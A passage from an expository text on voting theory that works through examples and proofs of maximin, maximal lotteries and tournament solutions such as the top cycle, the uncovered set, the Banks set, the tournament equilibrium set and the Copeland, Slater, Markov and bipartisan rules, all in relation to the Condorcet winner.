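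For example, suppose a beats b by five votes, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. Maximin elects a. If such a rule elected b instead, four voters with the ranking b, a, c could join, and b would have to stay among the winners. But a would then beat b by one vote and c by three, making a the Condorcet winner. In general, such a rule cannot elect an alternative that loses to some y by more than y loses to anyone.

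This doesn't yet exclude c, which loses to b by three votes while b loses to a by five. Suppose c wins. Copying every ballot doubles the margins to ten, six and two. If three voters with the ranking b, c, a then join, a beats b by seven votes, b beats c by nine and c beats a by five. The same test now excludes both b and c. By joining, the new voters have replaced a result that included c, their second choice, with a, their last.

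With three alternatives, maximin coincides with ranked pairs, the Schulze method, Kemeny's rule and Condorcet's own proposal to discard the weakest majority in a cycle. It can violate reinforcement, but it rarely does. Sophie Heilmaier calculated in 2020 that, as the number of voters grows, maximin violates reinforcement in 0.37% of the pairs of electorates that have the same winners.

For larger elections it is natural to ask for less than participation. Positive involvement requires only that a winner x still wins after a new voter who ranks x first joins. Maximin satisfies it with any number of alternatives, since the new ballot raises every margin of x by one and no other margin by more than one. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proved that no voting rule combines this condition with three others. The rule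 cannot also elect the Condorcet winner alone, never elect a Condorcet loser, and satisfy resolvability, which requires that one extra voter can turn any tied winner into the sole winner. Known rules satisfy any three of the four:

| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner alone | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Positive involvement | Resolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | no | yes | yes | yes |
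| Maximin | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | no |

Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle and elects every alternative that is then unbeaten. Maximin's last entry assumes that ballots may contain ties. When they don't, a version of maximin passes if it separates tied alternatives by their second-worst margins, and so on.

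Holliday's proof uses a sequence of five electorates, the largest with 261 voters, choosing among five alternatives. Allowing ten or a hundred extra voters to break a tie doesn't avoid the contradiction, because copying every ballot the same number of times restores it. It is still unknown whether the four conditions are compatible when there are only four alternatives.

### Choosing a lottery

The reinforcement conflict also disappears if the rule returns probabilities. A lottery p, which gives each alternative x a probability pₓ, is a maximal lottery if the sum of pₓ · m(x, y) over all x is at least zero for every alternative y. This means that an alternative drawn from p has an average margin of at least zero against every rival. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and there is only one when the number of voters is odd. Fishburn proposed the rule in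 1984, after Germain Kreweras had described a version that ignores the size of majorities. The alternatives with positive probability in Kreweras's version form the bipartisan set.

A Condorcet winner x gets probability 1. Putting all the probability on x satisfies the condition, since x has a positive margin against every other alternative. Any other lottery fails the condition against x, because it gives some probability to alternatives that have negative margins against x.

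Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, the part of reinforcement that requires a lottery chosen by two groups to be among those chosen by their union. If the sums above are at least zero for each group, they are at least zero for the union, because margins add. The nine-voter proof fails here because the double cycle has only one maximal lottery, which gives each alternative probability ⅓, while the other three voters choose a with certainty. The two groups share no lottery, so the condition does not constrain the union, and c can be elected. A rule that returns sets must treat the cycle as a tie that includes a, so a wins in both groups, which leads to the contradiction.

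Maximal lotteries violate the other half of reinforcement, which requires that when two groups have maximal lotteries in common, only those are maximal for the combined group. Suppose one pair of voters has the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a, and another pair has c, b, a and a, c, b. The only maximal lottery common to both pairs gives alternative a probability 1. With all four voters together, every comparison between two alternatives is a tie, so every lottery is maximal.

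Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency and a condition on similar alternatives. The condition applies to alternatives that are next to each other on every ballot, as near-copies are. Adding or removing copies must not change the probabilities of the other alternatives, and the copies must divide their share as they would in a contest among themselves. No set-valued rule satisfies both conditions. The original proof represented an electorate by the fraction of voters with each preference. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended the result to ordinary finite electorates, with weaker continuity assumptions and arbitrary real probabilities. They also showed that the theorem fails for any fixed finite number of possible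 alternatives.

Maximal lotteries leave the result to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, does so in almost every election. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig concede that choosing by chance would be hard to accept in a presidential election. They find it more suitable for a group that votes repeatedly on where to have lunch, or for dividing a budget, where the probabilities become shares. Holliday's theorem still applies to lotteries. Because maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner and never a Condorcet loser, an extra ballot with x in first place can sometimes cut the probability of x from 1 to something less, or from something positive to 0.

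### Should the Condorcet winner win?

The basic argument for Condorcet's principle is that if a group elects anything other than the Condorcet winner x, more than half the voters prefer x to the result and could agree to overturn it. In Fishburn's example, where Borda's rule elects b, those voters are the four who prefer a to b.

A Borda supporter can answer that these four voters are a bare majority, while six of the seven prefer b to c, and that counting the places between alternatives gives weight to how strongly people feel. But a ranking doesn't record that. The two voters who rank b, c, a may care very little about the difference between b and a, and c comes between b and a on their ballots partly because c entered the race.

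Holliday uses this to argue for Condorcet's principle. An alternative that would win every two-way race should win the full one, or the result depends too much on which losing candidates stayed in. In Fishburn's example, Borda's rule elects b when c is present, but if c, which loses to both a and b, withdraws, the rule elects a by four votes to three. Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues (2021), in *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules*, propose a related test that doesn't mention majorities. The test moves x and one rival to the top of every ballot, keeping their order on each ballot, and applies the rule. If any alternatives win this test against every rival, they should be exactly the winners of the real election. All scoring rules fail, and all Condorcet-consistent rules pass if alternatives that tie comparisons also count as Condorcet winners.

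This protection ends when there is no Condorcet winner. In the cycle with margins of five, three and one, maximin elects a, but if b withdraws, c beats a. The outcome under Condorcet-consistent rules can therefore also depend on which losing candidates run, though only in elections with cycles. Some of these rules are also less open to strategic voting than Borda's rule.

Donald Saari, a mathematician and leading defender of Borda, argues that the pairwise comparisons themselves are at fault. Three voters with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b put each alternative once in each place, so he thinks their ballots should cancel out. They do under scoring rules, but they still affect the majority margins. Grundbacher's example consists of such a cycle and two more voters, with the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c. These two split evenly between a and b, so a beats b only because of the three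 voters whose ballots should cancel out.

The reply is that two of those three voters prefer a to b, so they cancel out only if their opinions about c count as evidence about whether a is better than b. People who think a choice between a and b should depend only on how voters compare the two will keep the cycle in the count, while those who think the whole ballot is relevant will remove it.

Scoring rules satisfy both reinforcement and participation, which gives Borda's side a clear advantage. Defenders of Condorcet can point out that violations are rare where people have measured them, that the no-show paradox is avoidable with three candidates, and that instant-runoff voting violates both criteria and can still fail to elect the Condorcet winner. But they cannot dismiss the conflict as a side effect of cycles, because in Kardel's proof alternative *a* is the Condorcet winner among the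 three voters who join, and their arrival makes *a* lose.

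## Do the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and their refinements elect the Condorcet winner alone?

Yes, all of these rules elect the Condorcet winner alone when one exists. They use only the tournament. When there is no Condorcet winner, each rule takes one feature of a Condorcet winner and picks the alternatives that come closest to having it. The rules differ in how many alternatives they keep. In the five-alternative example, a beats b, c and e; b beats c and d; c beats d and e; d beats a and e; and e beats b. Here the broadest rule keeps all five alternatives and the narrowest ones keep three.

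### The top cycle

A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative. A dominant set extends this idea to groups: it is a non-empty set whose members each beat every alternative outside it. The top cycle is the smallest dominant set. It is also the largest solution that satisfies J. H. Smith's axiom, which requires the choice set to lie within every dominant set, so some authors call it the Smith set.

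A dominant set always exists, because the set of all alternatives has nothing outside it. There is only one smallest dominant set because, of any two dominant sets, one contains the other. If neither of two dominant sets B and C contained the other, B would have a member x outside C, and C would have a member y outside B. Then x would beat y because B is dominant, and y would beat x because C is dominant, which is impossible.

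An alternative with the highest score always belongs to the top cycle, since alternatives outside it beat only others outside it. In the example, a cycle runs through all five alternatives, so no smaller set is dominant and the top cycle contains all five.

The top cycle can keep an alternative that every voter likes less than another. These three voters also produce the five-alternative example:

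| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, d, a, e |
| 2 | d, a, e, b, c |
| 3 | a, c, e, b, d |

All three rank a above e, but e is still in the top cycle because it beats b, which beats d, which beats a.

### The uncovered set

An alternative x covers y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers. Peter Fishburn proposed it in 1977, and Nicholas Miller proposed it independently in 1980.

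In the example, e beats only b, while a beats b, c and e, so a covers e. This is the only case of covering. For instance, nothing covers d, because an alternative that covers d must also beat a, and only d beats a. So the uncovered set is a, b, c and d.

The uncovered set is never empty. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x has a higher score than y. An alternative with the highest score is therefore always uncovered.

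If every voter prefers x to y, then x covers y, because every voter who ranks y above some z also ranks x above z. The uncovered set therefore never picks an alternative that all voters rank below some other one, whereas the top cycle can, as it does with e. Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved in 2014 that the uncovered set is the largest tournament solution with this property.

Equivalently, an alternative x is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other alternative y in at most two steps, meaning that x beats y, or x beats some z that beats y. This is because y fails to cover x exactly when x beats y or x beats some other z that y does not beat, which means that z beats y. In the example, a reaches d through b. But e cannot reach a in two steps, because it beats only b, and b loses to a. The shortest route from e to a goes through b and d and takes three steps.

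A Condorcet winner reaches every other alternative in one step, by beating it directly, and an uncovered alternative reaches every other in at most two. The top cycle contains exactly the alternatives that can reach all the others in any number of steps, so it always contains the uncovered set.

#### Moulin's theorem

Moulin proved in 1986 that the uncovered set is the smallest Condorcet-consistent tournament solution that satisfies γ, which requires any alternative chosen from both B and C to also be chosen from B ∪ C.

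The uncovered set satisfies γ because an alternative that reaches everything in B and everything in C in two steps also reaches everything in B ∪ C. To see that no smaller solution will do, let S be any solution that meets Moulin's conditions and let x be uncovered. We can place each rival y in a small set from which S must pick x:

1. If x beats y, use the pair {x, y}. Here x is the Condorcet winner, so S picks it.
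2. If y beats x, there is some z such that x beats z and z beats y. Then x, z and y form a cycle, and equal treatment forces S to pick all three.

These sets together contain every alternative, so repeated use of γ puts x in the choice set of the whole tournament.

In the example, S must pick c from the cycles {a, c, d} and {b, c, e}, so by γ it must pick c from all five alternatives. Any solution that leaves out c here therefore violates γ, as the three smallest solutions in this section do.

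### The Banks set

The uncovered set and the Banks set both consist of Condorcet winners of parts of the tournament. Brandt shows that the uncovered alternatives are the Condorcet winners of those sets that have a Condorcet winner and are not contained in a larger set that has one. In the example, a is the Condorcet winner of {a, b, c, e}, b of {b, c, d}, c of {c, d, e} and d of {a, d, e}. The pair {b, e}, which e wins, does not count because it is contained in {a, b, c, e}.

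The Banks set is defined by applying the same test to chains. A chain is a set of alternatives without cycles, so its members can be ranked with each one beating all those below it. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *The structure of the Banks set*, build chains from the bottom. They start with any alternative, put one that beats it on top, then one that beats both, and continue until no alternative beats the whole chain. The Banks set contains every alternative that can end up on top. Jeffrey Banks introduced it in 1985 to describe what a committee of far-sighted voters can choose when it votes on the alternatives one after another.

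In the example, the chain a, b, c (from the top down) cannot be extended at the top, because d loses to b and e loses to a. The same is true of the chains b, c, d; c, d, e; and d, a, e. But the only chains with e at the top are e alone and e, b, and a beats both e and b. The Banks set is therefore a, b, c and d, the same as the uncovered set.

The Banks set always lies inside the uncovered set. Suppose x covers y and y is at the top of a chain. Then x beats y and everything below y, so x can go on top and the chain was not finished. Miller and colleagues report that the two sets are equal whenever the top cycle has at most six alternatives. With seven they can differ, as in this tournament from Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein:

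| Alternative | Dominion | Dominators |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, f, g | c, e |
| b | c, d, e, g | a, f |
| c | a, d, e, f | b, g |
| d | e, f, g | a, b, c |
| e | a, f | b, c, d, g |
| f | b, g | a, c, d, e |
| g | c, e | a, b, d, f |

Nothing covers d, because d beats e, f and g, while a loses to e, b loses to f, and c loses to g. But e, f and g form a cycle, so a chain with d on top can include at most two of them. Some alternative always beats the whole chain: c beats d, e and f; a beats d, f and g; and b beats d, e and g. So d is in the uncovered set, which is {a, b, c, d}, but not in the Banks set, which is {a, b, c}.

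In this tournament a, b and c each beat d, so d is a Condorcet loser within the uncovered set. This cannot happen within the Banks set, because Miller and colleagues proved that, when there is no Condorcet winner, some cycle passes through exactly the members of the Banks set. In the five-alternative example the cycle is a, b, c, d and back to a.

Brandt characterized the Banks set in a way that resembles Moulin's theorem. Strong retentiveness requires that if a solution picks x from the dominators of some alternative, it also picks x from the whole tournament. The Banks set satisfies this condition. If x tops a chain of dominators of y that no other dominator of y can extend at the top, we can add y at the bottom. Nothing can extend the longer chain at the top either, because any alternative that did would beat y and so would be a dominator of y that extends the original chain.

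The Banks set is also the smallest solution with this property. In the example, the chain c, d, e shows why any such solution must pick c. The dominators of e are a, c and d, and among these only c beats d. Every solution picks c from {c}, so a strongly retentive solution must also pick c from {a, c, d}, and then from all five. The same argument works for the top of any finished chain.

### Covering sets and extending sets

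The uncovered set and the Banks set both violate the strong superset property, which requires that removing unchosen alternatives leaves the choice set unchanged. In the example, neither rule picks e. But if we remove e, c beats only d, so b covers c. Both rules then pick only a, b and d, although they picked c when e was present.

Bhaskar Dutta's minimal covering set (1988) avoids this by testing sets instead of single alternatives. A set B is a covering set if, whenever we add one outside alternative y to B, some member of B covers y in the enlarged set. The test therefore compares each outsider only with members of B, not with other outsiders. The minimal covering set is the smallest covering set.

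In the example, {a, b, d} is a covering set. If we add c, it beats only d, and b beats both c and d, so b covers c. If we add e, it beats only b, and a beats both e and b, so a covers e. No smaller set works. A single alternative is a covering set only if it beats every other alternative. In a pair where x beats y, some z beats x unless x is the Condorcet winner. This z either beats both x and y or forms a cycle with them, so neither covers z. The minimal covering set is therefore {a, b, d}.

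The minimal covering set always lies inside the uncovered set, because the uncovered set is itself a covering set. For every covered alternative y, some uncovered alternative x covers y. We can find x by moving from y to an alternative that covers it, then to one that covers that, until we reach an uncovered one. If x covers y, it still does after we remove other alternatives.

Dutta also characterized his rule by axioms. In Brandt's version, the minimal covering set is the smallest solution that has the strong superset property and leaves out exactly one alternative only if something covers that alternative. Suppose S has both properties and picks the set B. For any y outside B, the strong superset property implies that S also picks B from B together with y, leaving out only y, so something covers y. B is therefore a covering set and contains the minimal one.

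Brandt introduced the minimal extending set, which repeats the construction with the Banks set in place of the uncovered set. A set B is extending if no alternative y outside B belongs to the Banks set of B ∪ {y}. The minimal extending set is the union of all extending sets that contain no smaller extending set.

*Minimal Extending Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig, 2014) uses the five-alternative example to show that the minimal extending set can contain fewer alternatives than the Banks set. The set {a, b, d} is extending for two reasons. If we add c, the longest chain with c on top is (c, d), and b beats both. If we add e, the longest chain with e on top is (e, b), and a beats both. No other extending set here is minimal, so the rule again chooses a, b and d.

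The minimal covering set and the minimal extending set agree on this tournament, but they differ on some tournaments with eight alternatives.

### The tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz's tournament equilibrium set, from 1990, discounts defeats by weak opponents. It counts only those dominators of an alternative y that the same rule picks when applied to y's dominators alone. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, call these the serious challengers of y. A non-empty set is retentive if it contains all the serious challengers of each of its members. The tournament equilibrium set is the union of the minimal retentive sets, those that contain no smaller retentive set.

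The definition is recursive. Because the dominators of y never include y, each step applies the definition to a smaller tournament, until it reaches tournaments with a single alternative.

In the example, the serious challengers are:

| Alternative | Dominators | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | d |
| b | a, e | a |
| c | a, b | a |
| d | b, c | b |
| e | a, c, d | a, c, d |

Both a and e beat b, and a beats e, so a is the only serious challenger to b. The three alternatives that beat e form a cycle, so all three are serious challengers to e.

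A retentive set that contains a must contain d, one that contains d must contain b, and one that contains b must contain a, so {a, b, d} is retentive and no smaller set is. A retentive set that contains c or e must contain a, and therefore b and d. The tournament equilibrium set is {a, b, d}.

The tournament equilibrium set lies inside the Banks set, which we can prove by induction on the number of alternatives. Let R be a minimal retentive set. If R contains an alternative without dominators, that alternative is the Condorcet winner, R contains nothing else, and the Banks set contains it. Otherwise, by the induction assumption, the serious challengers of each member of R belong to the Banks set of that member's dominators. The Banks set is strongly retentive, so they also belong to the Banks set of the whole tournament. Since they are in R too, the part of R that lies in the Banks set is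 non-empty and retentive. R is minimal, so that part is all of R.

Retentiveness also works with other rules. Brandt, Brill and colleagues, in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments*, use any solution S to pick the serious challengers, then define a new solution as the union of the resulting minimal retentive sets. If S is TRIV, which picks every alternative, all dominators are serious challengers and the new solution is the top cycle. If S is the top cycle, the example gives the table above, so the new solution picks a, b and d. For any starting rule, repeating the construction ⌊m/2⌋ times gives the tournament equilibrium set on every tournament with m alternatives.

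### What happens when there is a Condorcet winner

If x is the Condorcet winner, {x} is a dominant set, and no non-empty set is smaller, so the top cycle is {x}. The other five solutions always pick a non-empty subset of the top cycle, so they pick x alone.

This proof relies on the inclusions between the solutions. The top cycle contains the uncovered set, which contains the Banks set and the minimal covering set. The Banks set contains the minimal extending set and the tournament equilibrium set. We have proved all of these inclusions except the one for the minimal extending set. The Banks set is an extending set, so it contains at least one minimal extending set. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig proved that it contains all of them.

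We can also prove the result directly for each solution, which shows how each definition treats a Condorcet winner.

**Uncovered set.** The Condorcet winner x beats every other alternative y and everything that y beats, so x covers all the others. Nothing beats x, so nothing covers it, and the uncovered set is {x}.

**Banks set.** If a chain does not contain the Condorcet winner x, then x beats all its members and can be added at the top. A chain that cannot be extended at the top therefore contains x, and x is its top element because nothing beats x.

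**Minimal covering and extending sets.** In any pair {x, y}, the Condorcet winner x covers y, and y is not in the Banks set, so {x} is both a covering set and an extending set. Every covering or extending set must also contain x. If one did not, adding x would make x the Condorcet winner of the enlarged set, so x would be uncovered and in the Banks set, which the definitions rule out.

**Tournament equilibrium set.** We use induction on the number of alternatives. With one alternative there is nothing to prove. The set {x} is retentive, since x has no dominators and therefore no serious challengers. Let R be any retentive set and y any member of R other than x. The dominators of y form a smaller tournament with x as its Condorcet winner, so by the induction hypothesis x is the only serious challenger of y, and R must contain x. Every retentive set therefore contains x, so {x} is the only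 minimal one.

The last step needs only that x is among the serious challengers, so it also works if we pick them with any Condorcet-inclusive rule. One round of the retentive construction therefore makes every inclusive rule consistent, as it turned TRIV into the top cycle, whereas the construction with stable sets also needed majority rule on pairs.

In the changed version of the example, a also beats d, so it is the Condorcet winner. The set {a} is dominant, and a covers b, c, d and e. Every finished chain has a on top. For each of b, c, d and e, a is one of its dominators and beats the others, so a is its only serious challenger.

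| Solution | Choice in the original example | Choice in the changed example | Always lies inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d, e | a | – |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c, d | a | top cycle |
| Banks set | a, b, c, d | a | uncovered set |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, d | a | uncovered set |
| Minimal extending set | a, b, d | a | Banks set |
| Tournament equilibrium set | a, b, d | a | Banks set |

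Reversing the result between a and d cuts the top cycle from five alternatives to one. The alternatives b, c, d and e still form a cycle, but that cycle does not affect any solution in the table.

### Is there only one minimal set?

The three smallest solutions in the table rely on minimal covering, extending or retentive sets. Whether a tournament has only one minimal set of the relevant kind is a separate question from whether the rule elects the Condorcet winner alone. If a tournament could have several, the rule would have to return their union, and many of its good properties would be in doubt.

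#### Covering sets

Dutta proved by induction on the number of alternatives that every tournament has exactly one minimal covering set. We can also get the main step from the maximal lotteries described earlier, with every victory counted as a margin of one. Every tournament then has exactly one maximal lottery.

Let B be a covering set and let p be the maximal lottery on B. For any y outside B, some z in B covers y in B ∪ {y}. This means that z beats y, and so does every member of B that beats z, so an alternative drawn from p does at least as well against y as against z. It wins against z at least as often as it loses, and the same must hold against y. Therefore p is also the maximal lottery for the whole tournament.

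Since there is only one such lottery, every covering set must contain all the alternatives that have positive probability in it, so any two covering sets overlap. Brandt showed that, because this holds in every tournament, the overlap of any two covering sets is itself a covering set. The overlap of all covering sets is therefore the unique minimal covering set.

These alternatives are the bipartisan set, which therefore always lies inside the minimal covering set. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, constructed a tournament with 36 alternatives in which 27 form the Banks set and the other nine form the bipartisan set, so the minimal covering set contains nine alternatives outside the Banks set. In the five-alternative example, the Banks set contains c and the minimal covering set does not. Thus neither set always contains the other, although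 they always share at least one alternative.

#### Schwartz's conjecture

Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has exactly one minimal retentive set. This is the same as saying that no tournament has two disjoint retentive sets, because if two retentive sets overlap, their overlap is also retentive.

Schwartz's conjecture mattered because the tournament equilibrium set satisfies each of monotonicity, the strong superset property and stability exactly when the conjecture holds. Brandt proposed a similar conjecture for extending sets and showed that Schwartz's would imply it.

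In 2013 Brandt, Maria Chudnovsky, Paul Seymour and five co-authors refuted both conjectures by disproving the weaker one, about extending sets. They proved that a counterexample with about 10¹³⁶ alternatives exists, but did not construct one. Their proof uses the probabilistic method, showing that a random construction has some chance of producing a counterexample.

*A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) then gave a concrete counterexample to Schwartz's conjecture, with 24 alternatives. It consists of two copies, X and Y, of the same tournament on twelve alternatives, each divided into two halves of six. The first half of X beats the second half of Y and loses to the first half of Y. The second half of X beats the first half of Y and loses to the second half of Y. Each alternative loses to eleven or twelve others, some in each copy, but all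 its serious challengers are in its own copy, so X and Y are both retentive.

Brandt, Seedig and colleagues later explained how they had found this tournament. They proved that if a stable solution rejects an alternative, it must accept that alternative once all of its results are reversed. A computer search found a tournament with 13 alternatives in which the tournament equilibrium set rejects the same alternative before and after this reversal. Both times it picks the other twelve, which became X.

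The 24-alternative tournament shows why this breaks stability. Adding any single member of Y to X gives either the 13-alternative tournament or its reversed version, so the rule picks exactly X. γ̂ extends a choice shared by two sets to their union, so under γ̂ we could add the members of Y one by one and the rule would still pick X from all 24 alternatives. But the same argument starting from Y would make it pick Y. The tournament equilibrium set picks all 24, so it violates γ̂.

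#### Why Condorcet consistency survives

We showed earlier that γ̂ and majority rule on pairs together imply Condorcet consistency. That argument doesn't apply to the tournament equilibrium set, which violates γ̂. The induction proof above still applies, because it uses neither γ̂ nor the assumption that there is only one minimal retentive set. When a Condorcet winner x exists, {x} is retentive and every retentive set contains x, so {x} is the only minimal retentive set. The same reasoning applies to extending sets, so a tournament with two minimal retentive sets or two minimal extending sets never has a Condorcet winner.

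Dickey and Terzoglou proved that a tournament has only one minimal retentive set if at least one alternative has at most four dominators. This covers every tournament with a Condorcet winner, which has no dominators. The average number of dominators in a tournament with m alternatives is (m − 1)/2, so with up to ten alternatives some alternative always has at most four, and Schwartz's conjecture holds.

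Yang (2016) proved in *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set* that the conjecture holds for up to 14 alternatives. Earlier work had checked every tournament with up to 12 alternatives by computer. Yang instead studied which small tournaments can form a minimal retentive set. None with two or four alternatives can, and only 26 of the 456 non-isomorphic tournaments with seven alternatives can. If a tournament with at most 14 alternatives had two disjoint retentive sets, one of them would have at most seven members, which leaves few cases to rule out. The smallest counterexample therefore has between 15 and 24 alternatives.

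Nobody has found a concrete counterexample for extending sets. The 24-alternative tournament is not one, and a computer search for a suitable starting tournament failed. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig proved that the minimal extending set is neither monotonic nor stable, using the enormous tournament whose existence is known only from the probabilistic proof. They ask what it means for a rule to violate a desirable property if nobody may ever see an example. Their question is a fair challenge to judging rules by axioms alone, but it doesn't affect Condorcet consistency, which these rules satisfy on every tournament.

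The refutation did reopen some questions about how the solutions relate. If Schwartz's conjecture had been true, the tournament equilibrium set would always lie inside the minimal extending set, which would always lie inside the minimal covering set. Neither inclusion has been proved without the conjecture, and Brandt and Grundbacher list them as the two remaining open questions about inclusions between the commonly studied solutions.

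Dickey and Terzoglou proved that deciding whether the tournament equilibrium set contains a given alternative is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. This holds even on tournaments where every subset of the alternatives has only one minimal retentive set, so the number of minimal sets does not explain the difficulty. There are fast methods for computing the top cycle, the uncovered set and the minimal covering set. For the Banks set, deciding whether it contains a given alternative is NP-complete, but finding one member is easy. If we go through the alternatives in any order and keep each one that beats all those kept so far, the last one kept belongs to the Banks set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is always the last one kept.

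## Do the Copeland, Slater, Markov and bipartisan solutions elect the Condorcet winner alone?

All four solutions elect the Condorcet winner alone when there is one. The Copeland, Slater and Markov solutions score the alternatives, or orderings of them, and pick the best. The bipartisan set contains every alternative that has a positive probability in a certain lottery. In the five-alternative example, a beats b, c and e; b beats c and d; c beats d and e; d beats a and e; and e beats b. This example has no Condorcet winner, and the three scoring solutions pick a alone, while the bipartisan set contains a, b and d.

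### Copeland: counting victories

The Copeland set, from 1951, contains the alternatives that beat the most others:

CO(T) = {x : |D(x)| ≥ |D(y)| for every alternative y}.

In a tournament with m alternatives, a Condorcet winner has Copeland score m − 1. Every other alternative loses to it, so no other score exceeds m − 2. The Copeland set therefore contains the Condorcet winner alone.

In the example, the scores of a, b, c, d and e are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the Copeland set is {a}. In the changed version, where a also beats d, the scores are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the Copeland set is still {a}.

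The Copeland winners are also the alternatives that need the fewest reversed results to become Condorcet winners. To make x a Condorcet winner, we must reverse its result against each of its m − 1 − |D(x)| dominators. In the example, a needs one reversal; b, c and d need two each; and e needs three. The changed version reverses a's one loss.

### Slater: the closest ordering

Slater's rule, from 1961, looks for an ordering of all the alternatives that contradicts as few results as possible. The agreement of an ordering with a tournament is the number of pairs in which the alternative placed higher also beats the other. Then

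SL(T) = {x : x is at the top of an ordering with the highest agreement}.

Slater's rule is Kemeny's rule with every majority counted as a margin of one, and it elects the Condorcet winner x for the same reason. Moving x to the top of an ordering that puts k alternatives above it raises the ordering's agreement with the majority relation by k, so SL(T) = {x}.

In the example, the ordering a, b, c, d, e agrees with eight of the ten results, contradicting only d's victory over a and e's victory over b. No ordering does better, because every ordering contradicts at least one result in each of the cycles a, b, d and b, c, e, and the two cycles share no result.

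It is also the only ordering that contradicts just two results. One of the two must come from the cycle a, b, d and the other from b, c, e. The cycle a, c, d has no result in common with b, c, e, so the first must also belong to a, c, d, which means it is d's victory over a. The second must then also belong to b, d, e, so it is e's victory over b. The Slater set is therefore {a}. In the changed example, the same ordering contradicts only e's victory over b, and a is again on top.

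Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, defines the Slater rule by giving each alternative x a score, the smallest number of results we must reverse to remove all cycles and put x on top. The lowest score wins. The score equals the number of alternatives that beat x plus the fewest reversals needed to remove the cycles among all alternatives except x. It is 1 + 1 = 2 for a, 2 + 1 = 3 for b, c and d, and 3 + 1 = 4 for e.

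Copeland's rule counts only how many others beat each alternative, so it can differ from Slater's rule. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein give an example with four alternatives, here called w, x, y and z. w beats x and y, x beats y and z, y beats z, and z beats w. Copeland's rule picks both w and x because each has two victories. Slater's rule picks w alone, because the ordering w, x, y, z contradicts only one result, while every ordering with any other alternative on top contradicts at least two.

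### Markov: the winner stays at the table

Suppose the alternatives are table tennis players. In each round, the player at the table meets an opponent drawn at random from the other m − 1, and the winner stays. If x is at the table, it stays with probability |D(x)|/(m − 1), and each of its dominators replaces it with probability 1/(m − 1). In the long run, x spends some fixed share p(x) of the rounds at the table. The Markov set contains the alternatives with the largest share:

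MA(T) = {x : p(x) ≥ p(y) for every alternative y}.

This process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one, and the shares p(x) form its stationary distribution. In the long run x must leave the table as often as it returns. It leaves when it meets one of its dominators, and it returns when it is drawn against a player that it beats. The factor 1/(m − 1) cancels, so for every x

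p(x) · (number of dominators of x) = the sum of p(y) over all y in D(x),

and the shares add up to 1.

A Condorcet winner x has no dominators, so the left side of its equation is zero. The right side is the total share of all the other alternatives, so that share is also zero. Therefore p(x) = 1, and the Markov set is {x}.

The Condorcet winner is an absorbing state of the process because it never leaves the table once it gets there. Any other player at the table meets it in the next round with probability 1/(m − 1), so the chance that it has not reached the table after t rounds is at most (1 − 1/(m − 1))ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows. In the changed example this bound is (3/4)ᵗ, which is less than 6% after ten rounds.

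For the original example the equations are:

- p(a) = p(b) + p(c) + p(e)
- 2p(b) = p(c) + p(d)
- 2p(c) = p(d) + p(e)
- 2p(d) = p(a) + p(e)
- 3p(e) = p(b)

The solution is p(a) = 19/49, p(b) = 9/49, p(c) = 7/49, p(d) = 11/49 and p(e) = 3/49, so the Markov set is {a}. Although b, c and d have two victories each, d has the largest share of the three because it beats a, which has the largest share overall.

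In the tournament on w, x, y and z, the shares are 4/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 2/10, so the Markov set also includes w but not x. PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank websites, is based on a similar calculation.

Laslier and Laslier (2013), in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*, point out that the alternatives with a positive share are exactly those in the top cycle, so the shares rank its members. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member.

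### Bipartisan: a game between two players

The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. If one player's alternative beats the other's, that player wins one point from the opponent. If both name the same alternative, neither wins anything. The game also describes two parties that each choose a platform before an election, which explains the name.

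Let g(x, y) be 1 if x beats y, −1 if y beats x, and 0 if x = y. A player may choose by lottery. A lottery p is an equilibrium strategy if it does not lose on average against any alternative:

the sum of p(x) · g(x, y) over all x is at least 0, for every alternative y.

If both players use such a lottery, neither can gain by changing to something else. An equilibrium strategy is the same thing as a maximal lottery, which we met among the voting rules, with every majority counted as a margin of one, so one always exists. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton defined the bipartisan set in 1993 as the alternatives that it can draw:

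BP(T) = {x : p(x) > 0}.

If x is a Condorcet winner, every maximal lottery gives x probability 1, because a player who always names x never loses and beats any other lottery on average. The bipartisan set BP(T) is therefore {x}.

In the original example, a player who always names a loses to an opponent who names d. Suppose the player instead names a, b and d with probability one third each. The table shows this player's result against each alternative the opponent could name.

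| Opponent names | Result with a | Result with b | Result with d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
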